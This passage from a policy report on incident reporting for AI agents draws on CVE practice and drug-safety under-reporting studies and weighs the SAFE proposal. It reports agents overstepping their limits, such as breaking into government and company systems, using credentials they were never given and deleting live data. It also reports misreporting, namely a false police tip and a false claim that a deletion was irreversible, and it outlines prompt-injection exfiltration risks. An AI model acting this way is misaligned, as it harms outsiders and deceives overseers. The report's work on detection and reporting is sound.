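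A standard form makes it clear where to send a report about a tendency, but not when to close it. A new version of a program can remove a software flaw entirely, while a tendency can become less frequent without disappearing. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked outsiders far less often than Claude Mythos 5 did, but it would be strange to call GPT-5.6 Sol "fixed".

A record of a tendency should therefore give the behaviour, the exact model, the scaffolding, the task, the number of runs, and how many of them showed the behaviour. Where a CVE record would list a patched version, this one would list later measurements, how often the model appeared to treat the run as a test, and anything that reduced the rate. OpenAI's finding that its production safeguards made attacks much rarer belongs in the record, because a deployer can act on it without waiting for a new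 model.

The CVE system counts flaws separately if they can be fixed independently, a test that also does not work for AI models. Developers can seldom retrain away one behaviour without affecting others, so it is unclear whether two jailbreaks, or two ways of cheating on a task, need one record or two. It would be simpler to count by behaviour and the conditions under which it occurs, and to use one record when in doubt.

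Such a list could grow without end, because every model has thousands of odd behaviors and people disagree about which are faults. Requiring that each behavior be linked to a reported incident or reproduced by someone else would keep out most of the trivial ones. It would also keep out some serious tendencies that only the developer can test, so developers would need to be able to open records themselves.

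Risky combinations are closer to a type of mistake than to a single flaw. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The danger arises whenever a system combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. A catalogue entry for this pattern would let a travel company check its own agent before anyone attacks it. When a company sells the combination as a finished product, as Microsoft did, the product can still have its own CVE.

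### Linking incidents to flaws

Incidents and flaws need separate records. EchoLeak was a flaw with no known victims, while the Hugging Face breach was one incident with at least seven contributing factors. If each incident record could link to several flaws, and each flaw record to many incidents, a repair to one component would appear in the record of every incident linked to the flaw it fixed.

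The table shows how a few records might look. CVE identifiers would serve for the tool flaws that have them.

| Flaw record | Kind | Linked incidents | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's API deleted volumes at once | Tool | PocketOS | 48-hour delay by 1 May 2026 |
| Package server gave agents a route to the internet | Tool | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI told JFrog on 6 July 2026 |
| Agent uses a login it found outside its task | Model tendency | PocketOS, Hugging Face breach | Narrower tokens limit the damage |
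| Coding agent deletes live data without permission | Model tendency | Replit, PocketOS | A delay or confirmation step limits the damage |

The third row is the most useful. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both used logins that nobody had given them, and neither incident report alone would suggest that the problem goes beyond one company. But the resemblance may be superficial. OpenAI's research model had learned to get around obstacles, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why Opus 4.6 used the token. Each link should therefore have a role and a grade, such as "interacting" and "possible", like the entries for suspected causes in the incident report. Companies should also be able to contest a link. The CVE Program marks contested records as "disputed" and requires an explanation, which seems better than deleting them.

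At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys also argued that records should show how flaws combine into an attack. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), the programme has been testing a way to connect a component's record with the products that use it since 1 April, because products that share a flawed component may not all be vulnerable. Minutes of the CVE Board give the example of Microsoft adding its own status to a record about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In the same way, one travel company could state that the calendar connector's flaw affects its agent, while another could state that its agent is unaffected because it never opens private diaries.

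A public incident record that linked to an unrepaired flaw in the connector would show attackers where to look, so the receiving body should keep the link private until the joint release but tell the connector's maker at once. FIRST's case for an embargo assumes that attackers aren't already using the flaw. Agents complicate this because one may find a flaw while doing its job without alerting any attacker, but another copy of the same model could find it at any time.

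### Legal deadlines during an embargo

EchoLeak's embargo lasted about five months, while laws give companies days to report. Long embargoes and short reporting deadlines are compatible if early reports go to an authority and stay confidential. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, works this way. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026.

| Deadline | Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Severe incident affecting a product's security |
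|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker learns of it | 24 hours after the maker learns of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker learns of it | 72 hours after the maker learns of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

Makers report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. While the EU was drafting the law, security experts warned that a government store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves and spies. The concern is reasonable, and a register of agent flaws would need protection from them too. An early warning can at least leave out the technical details an attacker would need.

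The Cyber Resilience Act would not have forced Microsoft to report EchoLeak, because nobody was known to be exploiting it. The Act also leaves out many purely online services. Article 73 of the AI Act wouldn't have applied either, since EchoLeak caused no known harm. Other companies learned about EchoLeak only because Aim Labs and Microsoft chose to publish it.

### More reports than repairs

The CVE system, on which the software industry relies, nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs it for the US government, warned that its contract was about to expire, and CISA extended the contract at the last moment. Copies elsewhere, such as GCVE's, would preserve old records but wouldn't replace the staff who coordinate new ones. An incident system for agents would be safer if several governments paid for it.

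The NVD had already sharply cut back on adding severity and product data to new records in early 2024, leaving a backlog of thousands. The identifiers still worked, but companies that relied on the extra data to find flaws in their own products had to get it from other sources.

Then the number of flaws rose sharply. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives a total of 48,171 for 2025 and cites the analyst Jerry Gamblin's forecast of 70,135 for 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the actual count passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than 300 a day. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

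Gamblin told the July forum that the longer list of flaws is no catastrophe, since the CVE system exists to name flaws and the growth partly means that people are finding more of what was already there. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which supports this view. But somebody still has to read the reports, and the volunteers who maintain free software have the least time to do it. Participants complained of duplicates, false alarms and invented findings, and of AI-written reports so long that the real problem is hard to find.

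Repairs haven't kept up with discoveries. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Some of those reports were probably too recent for a repair, so the 4% fixed isn't a final success rate. AI may help with repairs too. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them all.

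The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is meant to get AI companies to share the work. For six months, selected companies may assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's software. A human must validate each finding, and the company should propose a fix where feasible. If the product's maker is not a numbering authority, the AI company must offer the maker a choice of authority and wait 72 hours before publishing a record itself.

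A list of agent flaws should borrow the requirement for evidence and, where possible, a proposed fix. If the flaw is a tendency, the evidence would be a set of replays and the fix might be a confirmation step. The list should start with flaws that someone other than the component's maker must act on, which is one of the reasons for publishing in the CVE rules. A connector that 2,000 companies need to update should have a record they can all find, but a bug in one travel company's private scaffolding can stay in that company's incident report.

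## Why most events go unreported, and what drug safety shows about raising the rate

Replays and shared identifiers only help with events that somebody reports. Drug regulators have depended on voluntary reports since the 1960s, and researchers have spent decades measuring how many events those reports miss. They usually measure the under-reporting rate, which is the share of events that never reach the reporting system. For drugs it is typically above 80%, and a new system for AI agents could easily start with a rate just as high.

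### Counting reactions that nobody reported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second, more thorough count, as in the hospital studies that compared staff reports with medical records. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 drug safety studies from 12 countries. Researchers in these studies searched intensively for drug reactions, using widely varying methods, then calculated the percentage that had never reached the local, regional or national reporting system. The studies produced 43 estimates, with a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The middle half lay between 82% and 98%.

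| Group of studies | Median under-reporting rate |
|---|---|
| All 37 studies | 94% |
| General practice, all reactions (5 studies) | 95% |
| General practice, more serious reactions (the same 5) | 80% |
| Hospitals, more serious reactions (5 studies) | 95% |
| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs (19 studies) | 85% |

The 94% figure is the median of very different studies, so it is a poor basis for estimating the number of events from the number of reports. Each report stands for five or six reactions if 82% go unreported, but for 50 if 98% do.

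Asking prescribers is one way to get a fuller count. Martin, Kapoor and colleagues (1998), in *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed ("black triangle") drugs*, used questionnaires sent to doctors in England whose patients had taken one of ten new drugs. Doctors were supposed to report every suspected reaction to a new drug, however minor, to Britain's Yellow Card scheme. On the questionnaires they described 3,045 suspected reactions and said they had reported 275 of them, or 9%. The true rate may be even lower, since doctors who return questionnaires are probably more likely than average to report reactions.

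Another way to measure underreporting is to have doctors write down every reaction they see. Millar (2001) describes a general practice whose doctors did this for six months. They recorded 272 reactions in 16,253 appointments but completed only one yellow card. Checks on days the doctors didn't know about suggested they had still missed 27% of reactions, which would put the true number nearer 370.

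The count that reports are compared against can itself be badly incomplete. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, compared Yellow Card reports with British hospital statistics for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. Where reports outnumbered hospital cases, the hospital statistics must have missed some cases or classified them differently.

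Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis destroys large areas of skin and often kills, yet Canada's reporting programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review describes an Australian centre that had reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions, so local habits evidently make a large difference.

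In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Alvarez-Requejo, Carvajal and Bégaud (1998) found that the missing reports mostly concerned milder and better-known effects, so voluntary reports could still reveal a new danger. The English questionnaires partly support this, though novelty seems to have mattered more than severity. Doctors had reported 32% of serious reactions missing from the drug's official information, but only 11% of serious reactions already listed there and 6.5% of listed minor ones.

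Agent reports would probably have the same bias. People write at length about the first time a coding agent deletes a company's database, but by the thirtieth they may assume that everybody already knows this happens. The bias would be tolerable in a system meant to discover new kinds of failure, but a serious defect in one meant to show whether deletions were becoming rarer.

### Why doctors don't report

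In 1976 the British drug safety specialist William Inman proposed a list of reasons for under-reporting that became known as the "seven deadly sins". Later researchers have added to it. A 2009 review by Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras of 45 studies found that under-reporting depended mainly on what health professionals knew and believed, and rather little on personal characteristics such as age or sex. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated that review with 65 newer studies from 36 countries and reached much the same conclusion.

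The table gives their figures for ten of the reasons. The last column has an invented version of each reason, as someone who builds or uses agents might say it.

| Reason | Studies that found it, of 65 | Average share of respondents in those studies | Version for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of what to report, or how | 56 | 37.8% | "Nobody got hurt, so it doesn't count" |
| Lethargy, including lack of time | 55 | 33.3% | "I'll write it up after the release" |
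| Complacency about products on the market | 30 | 28.6% | "They must have tested this model" |
| Diffidence, or fear of looking foolish | 29 | 26.9% | "Perhaps my instructions were bad" |
| Insecurity about the cause | 22 | 34.4% | "It could have been the airline's site" |
| No form available | 22 | 37.4% | "Who even collects these?" |
| Legal fears | 19 | 19.5% | "Legal will want to see this first" |
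| Indifference | 18 | 23.5% | "One odd booking won't teach anybody anything" |
| No sense of a duty to report | 12 | 20.9% | "That's the developer's job" |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 6 | 29.4% | "I sent one last year and heard nothing" |

Ignorance appeared as a reason for not reporting in 86% of the studies, but on average only 38% of the people in those studies cited it. People often quote study counts like the 86% as if they were shares of doctors.

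Legal fears appeared in 64% of the studies in the earlier review (29 of 45) and 29% of those in the later one (19 of 65), while the share of studies mentioning money rose from 11% to 21%. Both changes are weak evidence of a trend because the earlier review drew mainly on European countries and the later one mainly on Asian and African countries.

Surveys like these also miss unrecognised reactions, because a doctor who never realised that a drug had caused a rash can't give a reason for not reporting it. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 55 respondents had never reported a reaction, and 43 of them said they would have done so if they had recognised one. Of the 77 who had reported at least once, only 39 said they always reported what they suspected. The first group's main problem may have been failing to suspect reactions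 rather than neglecting to report them.

Some people also don't report because they think it would be useless. Januskiene, Segec and colleagues (2020), in *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors*, surveyed 2,918 people across Europe. The most common reason for not reporting a drug reaction was that it was already known (35%), and the next was that it was not serious (18%). A reporting body that wants to count familiar agent failures will have to tell people to report them.

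### What has raised the number of reports

The best-known trial took place in northern Portugal. Figueiras and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, divided the region's 6,451 public-sector doctors by area. Between March and July 2004, they offered 1,388 of the doctors a one-hour visit designed to address gaps in knowledge that an earlier study had identified. The other 5,063 carried on as usual.

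Before the visits, doctors in the first group had sent 7.6 reports per 1,000 physician-years. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the visits led to about 90 more reports per 1,000 physician-years, a tenfold increase, with a plausible range of about 4 to 28 times. Reports of serious reactions rose sixfold and reports of unexpected ones about thirtyfold, so the increase wasn't limited to minor or familiar reactions. The effect was strongest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for a year.

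Even after a tenfold increase, doctors filed only about 100 reports per 1,000 physician-years, or one report per doctor per decade. The doctors in Millar's practice noted 272 reactions in six months. The proportional increase in Portugal was large because reporting had started from almost nothing, and early campaigns to report agent incidents are likely to show large increases for the same reason.

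The gains from other programmes have faded too. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a medical centre that used posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders. Its reporting was 74 times that of two control centres during the programme, then gradually declined. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a children's facility where reporting had returned to its starting level after a year. The form of the training may also matter. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, which pooled randomised trials, found a clear effect for workshops but couldn't rule out that telephone calls had none.

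Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies of ways to get more reports.

| Method | Reports compared with usual practice | 95% interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training session, reminder card and report form | 3.0 times | 1.5 to 5.9 | Low |
| Questions about drug reactions added to the standard discharge form | 2.1 times | 1.1 to 3.8 | Low |
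| Letters or emails | 1.3 times | 0.4 to 3.9 | Very low |
| Payments combined with fines, training or reminders, first year | 4.3 times | 0.3 to 57 | Very low |

The single study in the second row deserves more attention than it has received. Hospital staff already completed a discharge form for every patient, so they didn't have to remember that a reporting scheme existed. A travel company could similarly add "Did an AI agent make this booking?" to its complaint form. This would also capture reports from customers who hadn't thought of their problem as an AI incident.

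The evidence on fees is weak. One of the two programmes in the last row paid doctors 1% of their salary for reporting and fined them twice that for missing a reaction. The other combined a similar payment with meetings and reminder cards. Neither programme tested money alone. The interval runs from a two-thirds fall in reporting to a 57-fold rise, which is too wide to justify much confidence in García-Abeijon and colleagues' view that payments are effective.

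None of the 15 studies counted false reports. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to pay for reports of agent incidents, because an AI model can write hundreds of plausible false reports in an afternoon. Volunteers who maintain free software already receive reports of invented flaws, even though they offer no payment.

Another approach is to accept reports from more people. Britain opened the Yellow Card scheme to patients throughout the country in 2005, and *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) assessed the results using the reports, interviews and surveys. Patients tended to report different drugs and reactions from those that professionals reported, and to describe how a reaction had affected their lives, so they added new information as well as more reports. Users of agents could also add information, since they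 know what they asked for and what went wrong afterwards, and a trace may not make either obvious.

### Three steps from event to report

Training, forms and fees affect different steps in reporting. Somebody has to notice that something went wrong, connect it with the agent, and send a report. If people noticed half of harmful events, linked 40% of those to an agent, and reported 30% of the ones they linked, 6% of harmful events would be reported. That is about the same as Hazell and Shakir's median reporting rate for adverse drug reactions.

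| Step | Share that passes | Events left from 1,000 | Reports if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the event | 50% | 500 | 120 |
| Somebody links it to an agent | 40% | 200 | 150 |
| Somebody reports it | 30% | 60 | 200 |

If a new law made everyone report every event they had linked to an agent, reports would more than triple, from 60 to 200, but 800 of the 1,000 events would still go unreported. Moderate progress on all three steps would achieve more. If people noticed 80% of events, linked 70% of those to an agent and reported 50% of the linked events, the system would receive 280 reports.

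The shares are averages, so they hide differences between kinds of events. A deleted database might pass the first two steps every time, while a slightly worse hotel that the agent chose because of a hidden instruction might never pass the first. Anyone applying the model to real data should do so separately for each kind of event.

### Where agent incidents get lost

The weakest step in reporting depends on the observer. Nobody has measured these shares for agents, so the entries below are judgements based on the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

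| Party | Noticing | Linking to the agent | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak, because it runs far more tasks than people can read | Easy once somebody opens the trace | Depends on duties and incentives |
| Deployer | Mixed: it sees complaints and blocked commands | Usually easy | Weak if a report could cost it customers |
| User | Good for obvious damage, poor for subtle errors | Usually easy | Weak: most would complain to the company or do nothing |
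| Outsider | Good if the loss is visible | Weak: nothing may indicate that an agent was involved | Weak, for lack of an obvious place to report |

Outsiders harmed by an agent face a difficulty that has no close parallel in medicine. A patient normally knows that they took a drug, but the person whom an agent removed from a waitlist had no way of knowing that an agent existed. Even Hugging Face, which had detailed logs, couldn't tell whose agents had broken in.

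Developers' automated monitors should help detect incidents, but they miss many. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and monitors detected the rest. The incidents weren't specifically harms caused by agents, whose actions monitors may fail to distinguish from ordinary work. The percentage also excludes incidents that both people and monitors missed.

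A company that relies on its alerts will miss events that customers could have reported, and a complaint that means little to an airline could give a developer information it was missing.

Events that staff notice can still go unreported, even within one company. OpenAI's on-call staff knew in June that agents were using the message board, but more than a week later the leaders in charge of incident response still hadn't heard about it.

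### Searching old logs

When developers learn of a new kind of failure, they can search the traces of past runs for earlier cases, which doctors mostly cannot do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its records and found attempts by the agents to reach the internet dating back to early May, two months before the intrusion. Anthropic was late to discover its model's false police tip, which also suggests that old logs hold incidents nobody has noticed.

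These searches find only what people think to search for. A company that looks back thoroughly will also appear to have a worse record than one that doesn't, for the same reason that a hospital with good reporting appears more dangerous.

A company can reduce both problems by reading a random sample of traces as well as searching for known patterns. Suppose it runs a million tasks a month, and reviewers read the full traces of 10,000 chosen at random. They find 12 events that should have been reported, but only one was. The company would estimate that about 1,200 such events occurred that month and that about 8% were reported. Because the sample contains only 12 events, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%, so the company would need to repeat the review for several months before claiming an improvement.

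It would help if companies published the number of traces they searched, the period covered and the patterns they looked for, along with the number of events found. Finding three cases in a search of every trace from a year would suggest that such events are much rarer than finding three in a keyword search of last week's traces.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Outsiders can't search a company's logs, but they can sometimes estimate how many events went unreported by checking how much two lists of events overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

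Suppose companies send 60 reports of agent incidents in a year, users send 40 through a separate channel, and 8 events appear on both lists. Companies reported 8 of the 40 events that users reported, or 20%. If they reported the same share of all events, their 60 reports represent about 300. The formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300

The two lists contain 92 different events between them, so about 208 appear on neither.

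The estimate depends heavily on those 8 matches. It would be 400 with 6 matches and 200 with 12. A correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 8 matches to about 277, with a 95% interval of roughly 180 to 480. Staff must also recognise when two reports describe the same event, which is hard if the company writes "payment outside policy" and the customer writes "it bought me a second flight". Shared incident identifiers would make this much easier.

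The method's assumptions are a bigger problem than chance. It assumes that an event's appearance on one list doesn't change its chance of appearing on the other, and that all events are about equally likely to be found. Serious events usually break these assumptions because they become widely known. The next table has the same totals as before, but the true number of events is 696.

| Events | True number | Companies reported | Users reported | On both lists |
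|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Minor | 672 | 48 | 28 | 2 |
| Total | 696 | 60 | 40 | 8 |

The combined estimate of 300 is less than half the true number. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right answers, 24 and 672, but the second figure is based on two matches and would halve if there were four.

How people report can also link the lists. If the companies forward users' complaints and count them as their own reports, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. Users who have complained to the company may instead feel they have done their part and never contact the public channel, which shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

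More fundamentally, the method can't count events that neither channel could have found. If an agent quietly copies a file and nobody looks at the trace, neither the company nor the user will report it. For agents, the 300 would estimate only the incidents that people were in a position to notice, and should be labeled that way. Randomly sampling traces is better where somebody has access to them, and comparing the two lists is most useful for harms that happen outside the company's logs.

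### Companies that know and stay silent

Most remedies for underreporting in drug safety are designed for people who would report if they knew more and had less to do. That broadly describes doctors, who are usually reporting a problem with somebody else's product. An AI developer is reporting a problem with its own. Even if it has recognised the event, a one-hour visit about how to fill in the form won't persuade it to report if it expects a fine, a lawsuit or bad press.

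Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that, because companies know more about their systems than regulators do, a reporting duty that ignores companies' incentives may produce only superficial compliance. They add that an overly broad or vague duty could discourage reporting or overwhelm the regulator with poor data. They would begin with compulsory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and collect the rest voluntarily. But companies are least likely to volunteer reports of events they recognise and would prefer to keep quiet, which is another reason to make early notices of listed control incidents compulsory.

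Underreporting also does more damage when there are few potential reporters. If 1,000 doctors each see one case of a new drug reaction and 94% of them don't report it, the regulator still receives 60 reports, probably enough to spot a pattern. If one developer's model causes most of a new kind of agent failure and that developer doesn't report it, the regulator may receive none. Doctors mostly leave out reactions that are mild or familiar, whereas a company has the strongest motive to leave out failures that are new and embarrassing, so the reassurance that Alvarez-Requejo and colleagues took from doctors' habits doesn't apply to companies.

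It is hard to tell whether a company's silence about an event is deliberate. Google was slow to disclose the Gemini break-ins, but a company may need weeks to find out what happened. It would help to know the dates on which staff noticed the event, linked it to an agent and decided whether to report it. A company that took seven weeks to notice needs better monitoring, while one that noticed on the first day and reported in the seventh week should explain the delay.

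## Who reports, to whom, how fast and with what protection

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have enough publicly known dates to distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure. In both, a developer's own agent did something nobody had asked it to do on a government website, and the government learned of it from the developer.

### Three intervals in two incidents

The first was at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the agency's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the aftermath through emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed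 Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. It wrote that the agent had read parts of program files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about two weeks later, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

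The second was in Philadelphia. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On the police department's page on unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

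| Interval | Medicare portal | False tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | At most 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) |
| Detection to notice | At least 29 days (to 10 September) | 9 days (to 7 October) |
| Notice to publication | About 14 days | 2 days (to 9 October) |

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Nearly all of the delay was in detection, so requiring notice on the day of discovery would have saved only nine days. In the Australian case, a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks.

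OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises the company's explanation. Waiting for a full account is understandable, but it is a bad policy because it delays repairs. The portal had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on its server, and Services Australia could have started fixing it after receiving two sentences and a web address. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have told the government sooner.

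The recipient was slow too. Staff at Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. We can't expect every organisation that an agent might affect to watch its inbox all night, so a notice should count as delivered only when a person acknowledges it. If nobody does so within a day, the sender should telephone the organisation or ask the national cyber security agency to do so.

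The third interval should sometimes be long, because publishing before the victim has repaired a flaw invites attacks. Software flaws are kept under embargo for the same reason. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases without naming the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Leaving out the names seems reasonable as long as the organisations themselves know everything about what happened.

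### Dividing the duty

The duty to report should fall on whoever can see the event and act on it. For most products that is the deployer, which holds the scaffolding's logs and has contracts with both the user and the developer. A developer that runs its own agents in training or tests also has the deployer's duties. The table applies this rule to the short list of incidents companies would have to report.

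| Party | Duty | First notice goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Report listed incidents involving its product, and lead the full report | Receiving body, developer and anyone harmed |
| Developer | Report listed incidents in its own runs; check whether other customers have the same problem | Receiving body, affected deployers and anyone harmed |
| Tool provider | Report intrusions that look like an agent's work; keep the logs when asked | Deployer, if identifiable, and receiving body |
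| User | None, unless the user is a business running the agent on other people's systems | Deployer or receiving body |
| Injured outsider | None | Receiving body, or the company whose service was involved |

Suppose the travel company's agent, trying to get the consultant a room in Lisbon, cancels a stranger's reservation. The stranger arrives to find no room and complains to the hotel. The hotel's log shows that the cancellation came through the travel company's account, so the hotel writes to the travel company and sends the receiving body a first notice. The receiving body replies with an incident identifier. The travel company finds the cancellation in its trace, adds its part of the report under the same identifier and tells the developer which model version was running. The developer suspends deletion of its copy of the records and searches for similar cancellations by other customers'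 agents. The hotel explains to the stranger what happened, because it has the stranger's address.

Nobody may skip the first notice on the assumption that somebody else has sent one, because then an event that four companies know about can go unreported. The receiving body will therefore get duplicate first notices and have to merge them. Merging takes its staff a few minutes each time, whereas a missing notice can leave investigators without the logs. Only one company, normally the deployer, writes the full report, and the others fill in their sections.

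The receiving body should also pass each notice on. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the current system without such a body, in which developers run several unconnected inboxes for different kinds of report, and a person who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to file the same report with each. Many people post the flaw on social media instead. An injured outsider knows even less than a researcher about where to report, and needs one public form that doesn't ask which model was responsible.

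### Open models and agents that report on themselves

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The developer has no traces of those runs, can't withdraw the model and may never hear about an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue that reporting should span the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy an agent. They criticise laws such as New York's RAISE Act that cover only models trained with a great deal of computing power, and would consider autonomy, tool use and the setting in which the agent works. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a worm that adapted as it spread between devices.

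If a travel company runs an open model on its own servers, it can easily take on the record-keeping that a developer would otherwise do. This includes keeping an exact copy of the weights and of any further training it gave the model. The case may be easier to investigate than usual, since no developer can retire the model before investigators finish their replays. The receiving body should still tell the model's publisher, which can warn other users and test for the problem in its next release.

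Someone who runs an open model on their own to defraud people won't report anything. A victim or a tool provider will find out first, and neither will probably be able to name the model. If the agent ran on a rented computer, the cloud company may hold the only record that connects it to a customer. The company shouldn't have to monitor everything its customers do, but it should have to preserve that record when the receiving body asks.

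Agents could also file reports themselves. They are present for the whole event and can write a report in seconds. But their reports can be false. In the Philadelphia case, Haiku 4.5 filled in an official form with something it had made up, and Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a deletion was irreversible. Matias and Zhang write that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its results, have an incentive to mislead investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. An attacker could also use a prompt injection to make thousands of agents report an incident that never happened, or to copy a customer's secrets into a report.

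It's worth trying a more modest version, in which the agent, or a second model reading its trace, raises an alert inside the company and a person decides whether to send a notice. The alert might be useful even if the agent carries on. When researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 directly in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, it often said that its attack would do harm, but it continued the attack in the same circumstances. However, a company shouldn't be reassured by a week without alerts.

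### The SAFE proposal

The AI industry has drafted its own reporting system. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. The named companies include Hugging Face, a recent victim, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems.

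Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out the scope. Members would report an incident if an AI system

- gets into or exploits someone else's system without permission,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. Reporting would not depend on the agent's intent or on whether it believed its surroundings were simulated. Otherwise, that belief would have been an obvious excuse for several of the 2026 break-ins. Members would preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials.

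| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The 72-hour step comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the others from Axios.

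The Medicare breach would clearly have been within this scope. If the four business days had started when OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, SAFE would have had a report by 18 August, more than three weeks before Services Australia got its email. The false police tip probably falls outside the scope, because anyone may use a public tip form and no confidential information leaked. SAFE covers security incidents, but agents can do a lot of harm without a security breach.

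The alliance published a request for comments in August, inviting developers, deployers, cloud companies, tool providers and researchers to take part. The draft was not binding, so a company that expects to look bad could stay out.

SAFE also offers its members no legal immunity. The alliance is relying on security companies' existing habit of sharing threat intelligence, and Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That habit may not extend to SAFE reports, because threat intelligence mostly describes what a criminal did to a company, whereas a SAFE report would describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face breach has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, so a lawyer asked to approve a candid account within four business days has good reason to object.

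The proposal names NASA's aviation reporting system as a model, and Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared an agent's scaffolding to an aircraft's flight recorder. But NASA's system uses written reports from pilots and others, not flight recorders. Accident investigators use flight recorders and have legal powers to obtain them. SAFE would ask for the kind of evidence accident investigators use, while offering less protection than NASA's reporters get.

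### How aviation protects reporters

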